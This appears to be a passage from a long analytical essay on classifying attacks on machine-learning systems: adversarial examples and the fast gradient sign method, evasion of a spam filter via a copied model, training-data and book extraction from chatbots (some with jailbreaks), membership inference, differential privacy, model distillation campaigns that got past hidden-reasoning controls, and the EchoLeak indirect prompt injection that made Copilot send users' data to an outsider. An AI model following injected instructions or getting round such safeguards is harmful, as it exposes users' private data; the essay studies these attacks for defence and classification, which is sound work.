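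Spring and colleagues also scored the flaw on the usual severity scale. They had to assume a reasonable worst case, and because the algorithm might be steering a car, the flaw got the maximum score, 10.0. They suspected a problem with the scale. It is hard to see how anyone could rate an algorithm on any scale without knowing what people use it for.

### How many small changes add up

An attacker can use the same mathematics as the developer. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

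$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓℓ measures how fast the loss rises as each number in the input increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every number in the input moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. For images with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, researchers often set ε at 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range.

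A linear classifier shows why this works. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and chooses a label by the sign of the total:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Suppose a positive score means "stop sign". To lower the score, the attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative one. Here is a picture of five pixels, with b = −2.10 and ε = 0.05.

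| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Contribution | Altered brightness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.45 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Constant | | | −2.10 | | −2.10 |
| **Score** | | | **0.30** | | **−0.15** |

The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, and the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign. No single pixel could have changed the classification, since even the most influential one, pixel 3, lowers the score by only 0.15.

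The effect grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight had a size of just 0.01, moving each number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, would shift the score by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. A classifier can therefore handle random camera noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

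Neural networks behave roughly linearly only over short distances, so stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and staying within ε of the original input. An attacker without the model's parameters can run the same calculation on a copy.

### An email filter that gave away its scores

A case that relied on copying a model entered the public registers eleven days after CERT/CC's notice. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter that wrote its scores into email headers, the lines of technical information that travel with a message. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case study from a MITRE catalogue, researchers at the firm Silent Break Security collected these scores, trained their own model to imitate the filter, and studied the imitation to learn what kind of message would score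 well. They could then write malicious emails that the real filter rated favourably.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how much this mattered. The engine detects spam, not viruses, and the exposed score was an interim figure that the product did not use directly for blocking. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusts its scoring for each recipient in real time. The attack also depended on other mail servers bouncing messages sent to non-existent addresses, because the bounced messages carried the scores. Proofpoint advised customers to reject messages to non-existent addresses earlier and said they could stop adding the scores to headers.

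The flaw could have an ordinary record because it involved one product, one vendor and one exposed score. Customers could check whether they used the filter, and they had something to change. CERT/CC could not give readers of VU#425163 a specific product to check for or anything to change.

The attack involved both model extraction and evasion, but each register recorded only part of it. MITRE rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, scoring a low loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, although its description mentions delivering malicious emails. AVID (2023), a register of AI failures, filed the case as an adversarial example, the usual term for an input altered to fool a model. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the underlying weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", which describes neither the extraction nor the evasion.

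The two halves also need different fixes. Removing the scores from the headers stops outsiders from copying the filter this way, but the filter still misjudges the same emails. Someone who had already built a copy could keep using it until Proofpoint's updates made it obsolete.

### A defect, or a property of the data

CERT/CC placed the flaw in the training algorithm. A year earlier, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had traced it to the data. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change δ that the rules allow:

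$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

They claimed that ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. People can't see these patterns, but training rewards accuracy alone, so a model uses them as readily as it uses ears and tails.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. A cat might still look like a cat but carry the label "ship". A new model trained on these seemingly mislabelled images classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. In a harder version, the researchers reassigned the classes by a fixed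 rule, so that the visible features consistently indicated the wrong class. The model still scored 43.7 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training.

The small alterations must have contained real information about the classes. This also explains why an image that fools one model often fools another, since both have learned the same hidden patterns. It would therefore be odd to blame gradient descent, because any method that optimizes only for accuracy can benefit from using those patterns.

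The strongest evidence on the other side comes from altered images that don't behave this way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points. They reasoned that if an altered image fooled the original but hardly affected the others, it could not depend on a pattern in the data that all five had learned. Instead, it exploited a flaw specific to the original's parameters, which they term an "adversarial bug". Many of the smallest successful alterations were of this kind, while larger ones mostly used real features.

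The bugs were also fragile. When the researchers applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to altered images designed not to fool other copies, the model returned to the correct answer about 86 per cent of the time, compared with under 5 per cent for images from a standard attack.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated another of the 2019 experiments, in which Ilyas and colleagues had filtered the training images to leave mainly robust features and reported that ordinary training then produced a much more robust model. In the repeat, with alterations of up to 8/255, such a model was right only 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features remaining in the filtered images. If they are right, the result is consistent with the theory, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it. Ilyas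 and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that adversarial examples could also have other causes.

A third account attributes the vulnerability to how networks store what they learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once, and the nudges add up much as the pixels do in the table above. In small artificial networks, more overlap made the attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence that more robust versions have less overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to the one from 2019 by explaining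 that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to represent.

This does not settle whether adversarial examples are a vulnerability. Those who see a defect can reply to Ilyas and colleagues that the cause does not matter, because CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability includes design decisions, and choosing to train for accuracy alone is one. Vendors sometimes treat model flaws as vulnerabilities in practice. Spring and colleagues mention CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by improving its machine learning models.

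The reply is that a property shared by nearly every classifier can't show which systems are in danger. Spring and colleagues themselves observe that stickers on stop signs were no threat to machine learning before self-driving cars existed. An app that sorts holiday photos may be as easy to fool as a face scanner on a laboratory door, but nobody gains by fooling the app.

The second argument is better for deciding what to record. Sensitivity to small changes is a weakness of trained classifiers in general, whatever its cause. It becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can alter the input and the system's security depends on the classifier's output. VU#425163 therefore describes a weakness, while the Proofpoint record describes a minor vulnerability.

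### How robust classifiers have become

Adversarial training is still the most widely studied defence. Instead of minimising the loss on the training examples as they are, the developer minimises the loss after the worst permitted change to each one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the condition under "max" means that no number in the input may change by more than ε.

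*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained in this way, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 75.28 per cent under a standard attack with a limit of 8/255. An attacker can therefore spoil about one in five of the answers the model would otherwise get right. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5 per cent on unaltered images. A company that switched to the robust model would get partial protection but about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

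Accuracy is lower on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The classifiers were right on 71.0 to 79.7 per cent of unaltered images and 42.2 to 62.3 per cent of images under attack, even though the limit on alterations was only 4/255.

These figures also assume that the attacker stays within the limit. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained models resisted small changes well, but on CIFAR-10 they failed once the limit reached about 32/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When only each model's worst result was counted, accuracy was below that of random guessing.

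Reznik and colleagues dropped the limit. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust classifiers would confidently place in different classes, then asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. Each classifier matched the participants' answers 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures designed to split it from another model, about the rate expected by chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

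The researchers chose these pictures to cause disagreement, so the result is weak evidence of how the models perform on ordinary photographs. But 17 other robust models not used in the selection also agreed with people less often (67.3 per cent) than people agreed with one another (81.3 per cent). Robust training has made classifiers more stable, but they still don't classify images as people do. The search method needed only the models' outputs, not their parameters, so an attacker who can create a whole image could look for similar cases.

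### Road signs, reworded spam and chance mistakes

A sticker on a stop sign doesn't fit the mathematics very well, because it changes a few pixels a great deal instead of changing every pixel slightly. Spring and colleagues think researchers adopted the limit on small changes largely because it is easy to analyse. The limit doesn't match how most computers work, since someone with permission to alter a file can alter all of it. The sticker is still evasion if people read the sign correctly and the car's classifier gets it wrong. If a vandal paints a convincing speed limit over the sign, human drivers will misread it too. The classifier's output is then correct, and the weakness is in how the highway authority looks after its signs.

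An attack that fools a car's classifier may also fail to endanger the car. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that demonstrations tend to ignore changing light, noisy data, backup sensors and the difficulty of getting access. A car that also uses a map might still stop at a sign its classifier misread. In a case recorded in PromptRiskDB, phishing sites got past a model that looks for imitations of well-known brands, but other parts of the detection system caught them. Anyone recording that evasion as a vulnerability would have to specify whether it was a vulnerability of the model or of the whole system.

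Writing spam that avoids certain words requires no gradient, no copy of the filter and perhaps no technical knowledge. It still counts as evasion if the sender chose the words to get past the filter, and the Berkeley researchers included rewording among their eight attacks. But an honest shopkeeper who writes a plain, polite advertisement may produce the same text, so nobody can tell the two apart from a single delivered message. Treating an error rate as the policy helps here. If a filter normally stops 99 in every 100 spam messages but lets through 60 in 100 written a particular way, it has a weakness that others can exploit, whoever discovered it.

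Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a model's error counts as a successful attack only if an adversary could feasibly cause it and it defeats something the system is supposed to achieve. If a model misreads a sign because snow has covered it, the error is not an attack because no adversary was involved, but it could still reveal a vulnerability if someone could cause the same error with white paint.

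An attacker can also exploit mistakes that a classifier already makes. The robust CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies one ordinary photograph in sixteen, so someone with a hundred unaltered photographs almost certainly has one that it gets wrong, and can submit that one. Definitions of evasion as *altering* an input exclude this attack. The older Berkeley scheme covers it, along with the spammer who tries many campaigns and keeps whichever gets through.

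## Privacy attacks: training data recovered from ChatGPT and models copied through their answers

In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to get accurate information out of a model, such as a real person's phone number or a page from a real book, whereas an attacker who uses evasion wants a wrong answer. NIST's taxonomy also includes a quite different kind of loss under "privacy", in which the attacker learns how the model itself works.

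### Training text from ChatGPT

Language models memorize some of their training text word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguish two ways of finding it. A passage is "discoverably" memorized if the model completes it when given its real beginning, which only helps someone who already has the training data. A passage x is "extractably" memorized if an attacker without that data can construct a prompt p for which

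$$\text{Gen}(p) = x$$

where Gen is the model's procedure for generating text.

The researchers mainly attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. At first it seemed to have memorized very little. In 50 million tokens of output, only 0.02 per cent belonged to passages copied from the web, compared with about 0.85 per cent for a similar OpenAI model that had not been turned into a chatbot. The researchers then found an odd kind of prompt that made the chatbot abandon its usual style and produce text resembling web pages, which led it to reproduce memorized text about 150 times as often.

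OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers compared its outputs with a 9-terabyte collection of four public datasets. They counted an output as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. To choose that length, they checked news articles written after the datasets were complete. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap between the articles and the datasets was longer than 25 tokens, and the researchers doubled this to be safe.

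With $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including poems, computer code and an exact bitcoin address. The longest was over 4,000 characters of a website's terms of service. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9 per cent contained memorized details such as phone numbers and email addresses. These totals are probably too low, because when the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, while their own collection contained only 70.

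The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days before publishing. In their paper, they thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate it. The attack did not work on any other production model they tested, and gpt-3.5-turbo is now several generations old.

But blocking the prompt did not remove the memorized text from the model. The researchers gave the chatbot the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest recovered passages. It completed the next 50 tokens only 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the similar model without chat training. A developer who ran this standard test on the chatbot alone would have concluded that it was safe. In software security terms, chat training hid the underlying weakness, which was the memorized text, but did not fix it.

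### Whole books from newer models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. Here are their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

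| Model | Needed a jailbreak | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorized, yet most of their attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered nothing.

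They notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. When the 90 days ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models.

The same result can belong in different NIST categories depending on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers had to bypass restrictions on the model's use, so the attack was misuse enablement as well as a privacy attack. Grok 3 continued the novel when asked, so that attack was only a privacy attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls between the two because it needed no jailbreak, but the researchers had to work around a filter against reciting copyrighted text.

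In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, published in March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues further trained three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books not used in this training. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of some of these books.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) calls the measure behind that figure invalid. Cooper co-wrote both the ChatGPT study and the study of four commercial models. The measure counts any run of five matching words and pools 100 attempts at each passage, whereas researchers normally require about 37 matching words in a row. A competent English writer will produce many five-word matches by chance. The summaries could also reveal some of the book's wording, although Liu and colleagues removed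 five-word overlaps with the prompt. Cooper also faults the study for lacking control experiments, but Liu and colleagues report two, which put the level expected by chance well below their results.

Their own breakdown supports the main criticism. When they trained on one author and tested on others, the models covered 48.5 per cent of the average book, but only 5.6 per cent of that coverage came from runs of 50 words or more, or about 2.7 per cent of the text (0.485 × 0.056). Some results were much higher, including 68.9 per cent of *Coraline* from GPT-4o. Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine and agrees that further training can bring back text that chat training had suppressed. This is enough to show a weakness, but the 85–90 per cent figure does not reliably measure its size.

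### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out only whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, the answer could reveal someone's diagnosis. Researchers define membership inference as a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to include a record, then trains a model. The attacker, who has the record and can query the model, must guess whether the record was included.

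Over many rounds, the true positive rate is the share of included records that the attacker correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the share of excluded records that the attacker wrongly says were included. Both matter because an attacker who always says "included" would get 100% on both rates without distinguishing included records from excluded ones.

The simplest strategy is the loss-threshold test. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the attacker guesses "included" whenever the loss on the record is below a threshold τ. The test can wrongly flag text that the model has never seen but can easily predict.

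The likelihood-ratio test corrects for this. The attacker trains some models with the record and others without it, and compares how likely the observed loss ℓ would be in each case:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record included})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record excluded})}$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests the record was included. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes losses follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the greeting and 1.0 for the address.

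| Text | Observed loss | Average loss if included | Average loss if excluded | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common email greeting | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| An unusual home address | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 90 |

A loss-threshold test with τ = 1.5 would flag the greeting as training data and miss the address. The likelihood ratio shows that the greeting's loss is no evidence either way, while the address's loss is about 90 times as likely if the model had trained on the address as if it had not.

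Nobody outside a large AI company can train dozens of models comparable to ChatGPT, so Nasr and colleagues checked its output for memorized passages with a test that doesn't require them. They compared how well the model could predict each passage with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A passage that is easy to predict but hard to compress is probably memorized. At the lowest threshold, a manual web search found more than 30 per cent of the passages that the test selected. The researchers regard this as high precision, though an attacker might still have two false passages for every real one.

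This step makes the ChatGPT experiment an attack. Without a test like this, someone who lacks the 9-terabyte collection can't tell which of the plausible phone numbers in ChatGPT's output are real.

### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how well any strategy can do in the guessing game. The developer adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the finished model. Formally, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

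$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to guess "included". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the true positive rate can be at most 2.718 × 1 per cent, or about 2.7 per cent, plus δ, which developers normally make tiny. Given 1,000 people in the training data and 1,000 outside it, an attacker who wrongly labels 10 of the outsiders as members can expect to identify at most about 27 of the real members, compared with 10 by guessing at random.

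| ε | e^ε | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% |
| 4.61 | 100 | 100% |
| 19.61 | 328 million | 100% |

The last value is the total ε that the US Census Bureau announced for the 2020 census redistricting data. For this value, the formula gives a ceiling of 328 million per cent, which has no effect because no rate can exceed 100 per cent. The ceiling would constrain an attacker only at a false positive rate below about one in 328 million.

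The census data may still be hard to attack, because the formula covers the worst case, including an attacker who already knows every other record. The noise may defeat real attackers far more often than the formula guarantees. But a buyer or regulator can learn very little from the words "differentially private" without the value of ε.

The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If ten web pages repeat someone's address, protecting each page with ε = 1 gives the address only ε = 10, which is useless at a 1 per cent false positive rate. Models are also most likely to memorize repeated text. Nasr and colleagues found that removing duplicates only slightly reduced the amount of text they could extract from Pythia models, apparently because the process had missed many partial copies.

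### Leaks without an attacker

Cooper describes memorization as a property of the model and extraction as a property of its output. Both can happen without bad intentions. A teacher who asks a chatbot to continue the first line of a novel may receive the next page, as the tests on Grok 3 suggest. Liu and colleagues warn that a company that trains a writing assistant on plot summaries may unintentionally cause the model to start reproducing memorized passages from other authors.

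Under the Senate definition, memorized text can still be a vulnerability in these cases, because the test is whether a third party *could* exploit it. It is less clear whether the leak counts as a security incident. The U.S. Senate bill S. 5061 covers events that make it easier for an unauthorized party to extract information "about the behavior or characteristics" of an AI system, and a stranger's phone number is arguably neither. The bill also covers events that make it easier to manipulate the system and so subvert confidentiality. That fits the attack on ChatGPT, but not a chatbot that outputs the number in reply to an innocent question, even though the stranger is just as exposed.

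Memorized text raises copyright questions as well as privacy ones. A German court ruled against OpenAI that both the memorized copy inside a model and the copy in its output can infringe copyright. Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal. In two American cases, courts found that training can be fair use, a defence that permits some copying, but the authors who sued had failed to show that the models could reproduce much of their work. Courts may also consider how easily someone can extract the text and whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

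A novelist who jailbreaks a model to recover their own book is carrying out a privacy attack in NIST's sense, but may also be gathering evidence for a lawsuit. Cooper published the critique of Liu and colleagues because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study. Cooper also points out that whether a model reproduces a book's text and whether it replaces the book in the market are separate questions in copyright law. For example, an imperfect copy that takes $120 and hundreds of requests to extract may prove memorization without reducing the author's sales.

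### Copying the model itself

An attacker can also use a model's answers to learn about its parameters. A language model's last layer turns d internal numbers, h, into a score for each token in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so every list of scores is a combination of the same d columns of the matrix W. Given enough lists, someone can work out d by counting how many are independent of one another. The same calculation recovers W, except for an unknown change of coordinates: for any invertible d × d matrix A,

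$$Wh = (WA)(A^{-1}h)$$

and the scores are identical on both sides. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this idea to recover the last layer of production language models through queries. This is model extraction in the strict sense, because it yields actual parameters, though only a small part of the model.

Distillation copies what a model can do without recovering any of its parameters. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a developer distills a competitor's model.

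OpenAI began complaining publicly about such copying in early 2025. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. In late June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack". Anthropic's September threat report (2026) covers seven companies, and the table gives its figures for all except SenseTime and MiniMax.

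| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and campaigns for the export controls it says the copying undermines. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other firms. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said the campaigns had drawn on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government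 was probably aware of them.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies gathered, so even the smaller campaigns could have improved the student models significantly.

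### Whether paid answers can be stolen

The September report describes at least three kinds of wrongdoing. Some of the accounts relied on stolen credit cards and access keys, which is ordinary fraud and illegal whatever the customers wanted from the model. Some companies also obtained Claude's raw reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer. Anthropic deliberately withholds this text, and the companies found ways past the control. This is a vulnerability in the traditional sense, because a particular mechanism protected secret information and Anthropic can repair that mechanism.

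The remaining exchanges are harder to classify, because in each one a customer asked a question and received the answer Claude would have given anyone. The companies broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China, but no single answer revealed anything Anthropic had tried to keep secret. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation itself as a legitimate technique and the companies' access as a violation of terms of use, but they call the campaigns "malicious".

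Distillation arguably breaks confidentiality even if no single answer is secret, because millions of answers together may reveal something about a model that no customer is supposed to have. A restaurant, similarly, sells its dishes to everyone but may still guard its recipes. On this view, the exploitable weakness is that the answers are informative. Customers pay for informative answers, so, as with the spam filter that learns its word weights, a developer can't remove the weakness without damaging the product.

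Anthropic's listed defences against distillation are detecting suspicious patterns of use, sharing information with other companies and checking certain accounts more carefully. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers. The federal agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. That amounts to poisoning the copier's training data, much as Nightshade does for artists. A developer that wrongly suspected a paying customer would give that customer deliberately worse answers.

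Copying a model can also expose the data of the copying company's own users. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their users' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, so people who thought they were using its Kimi model were sending their information to Anthropic. These users lost privacy because a company they trusted passed on their data, not because anyone extracted it from a model.

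### A separate category for model theft

"Privacy" therefore groups together losses that have different victims and different remedies.

| What someone obtains | Who loses | Likely remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | The person it describes | Data protection law; removing the data and retraining |
| Copyrighted text | The author or publisher | A copyright claim; filters; a licence |
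| Parameters or hidden reasoning | The developer | Trade secret law; repairing the interface |
| Abilities, through ordinary answers | The developer | A contract claim; closing accounts |

A company can complain of being copied and also be accused of copying. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint about distillation beside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors in September 2025, which paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The authors had accused Anthropic of downloading pirated books to train its models. Their claim concerned how Anthropic acquired the books and did not depend on whether its models had memorized them.

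S. 5061 lists "model theft or extraction attacks" separately from "privacy-based attacks", while NIST keeps both under privacy. The best argument for separating them is that they need different defenses. Differential privacy doesn't stop someone from copying a model, and closing fraudulent accounts does little for a person whose address a model has memorized. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) also separates the two. It classifies attacks by whether they start from data or a model and which of the two they affect, so membership inference and training data extraction go from model to data, while model extraction goes from model to model.

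The same survey gives the best argument against keeping the categories separate, which is that one attack often leads to another. Someone with a copy of a model can search it for traces of the training data without the developer seeing the queries. Wang and Luan also cite work in which poisoning a model made membership inference easier. But an incident record can capture such combinations without merging the categories if it allows several entries, which the Proofpoint case also needed.

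A separate category seems better on balance, but "theft" is a poor name for it. The word also covers break-ins to a server, and it could easily be taken to include all distillation, which may involve no weakness in the model. It would be more useful to count only attacks that obtain something the system was built to withhold, such as the last layer of a commercial model or Claude's hidden reasoning. This would exclude ordinary answers bought through false accounts, where the fault lies mainly in how the seller checks its customers.

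## Indirect prompt injection and the original meaning of abuse

An AI assistant that reads its user's emails and files to answer questions can leak information its model never learned. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, which it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. A single email from an outsider could make Copilot send the recipient's private data to the outsider's server.

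### From an email to an outside server

The attack combined three features of the system. Anyone could send text to Copilot by emailing an employee. Copilot had permission to read whatever that employee could read. The application could also contact outside servers while it displayed an answer, which allowed data to leave the system. The email looked like ordinary business text but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email as background and follow the instructions.

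*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three safeguards that should have prevented this: a classifier that looked for hostile instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a restriction on which outside sites the application could contact. The attack got past all three. The attacker needed no account at the company. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot from time to time.

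Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer.

Aim's researchers considered EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. But Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, describes it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025) as an extended variant of an attack already found in a dozen products. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the data theft, though an assistant that reads untrusted text could still give its user false answers.

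### Instructions and data in one stream

Copilot obeyed a stranger because a language model receives instructions, questions and retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. From that sequence it calculates how likely each possible next token is:

$$p(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n)$$

Nothing in this expression records who wrote each token. A developer can put labels around outside text, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence, and the model may not give them enough weight.

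In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could leave instructions in a web page, an email or a piece of code for somebody else's model to retrieve. They named this indirect prompt injection. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker would be the person typing the prompt. The paper argued that if a model acts on what it reads, processing an untrusted document is like running an untrusted program. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. They also described an attack in which instructions in an email make an assistant look up personal data and send it out, which is roughly what EchoLeak did two years later.

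They noted a resemblance to backdoors, since in both cases an attacker's text takes over a model's behaviour. But injection requires less skill and money, and almost no control over the model. The attacker doesn't have to get anything into the training data, let alone 250 documents.

Greshake and colleagues sorted the dangers by the harm done because they expected the techniques to change. Their six headings were information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Fraud, malware and manipulated content closely match NIST's 2024 examples of abuse through indirect prompt injection. Information gathering fits under privacy, and loss of availability already had its own category. "Abuse" in this sense seems to have covered cases where the assistant keeps running and leaks nothing but follows an attacker's instructions.

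Even some people close to the project understood the name differently. Robust Intelligence, a security company where two of the 2024 report's authors worked, described abuse as using generative AI to create harmful media or content that supports cyberattacks.

### Four labels for one email

EchoLeak has something in common with all four of NIST's original categories, and each would lead a defender to do something different.

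| Label | What fits | What doesn't fit | What a defender would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The attacker wrote an input for a system already in use | The main aim was to obtain data, not a wrong answer | Improve the detection of hostile text |
| Poisoning | The attacker planted text where the system would find it | Nobody changed any training data | Check the sources and delete bad documents |
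| Privacy attack | Private data reached an outsider | The data was in the user's files, not in the model | Limit what the assistant can read and where it can send data |
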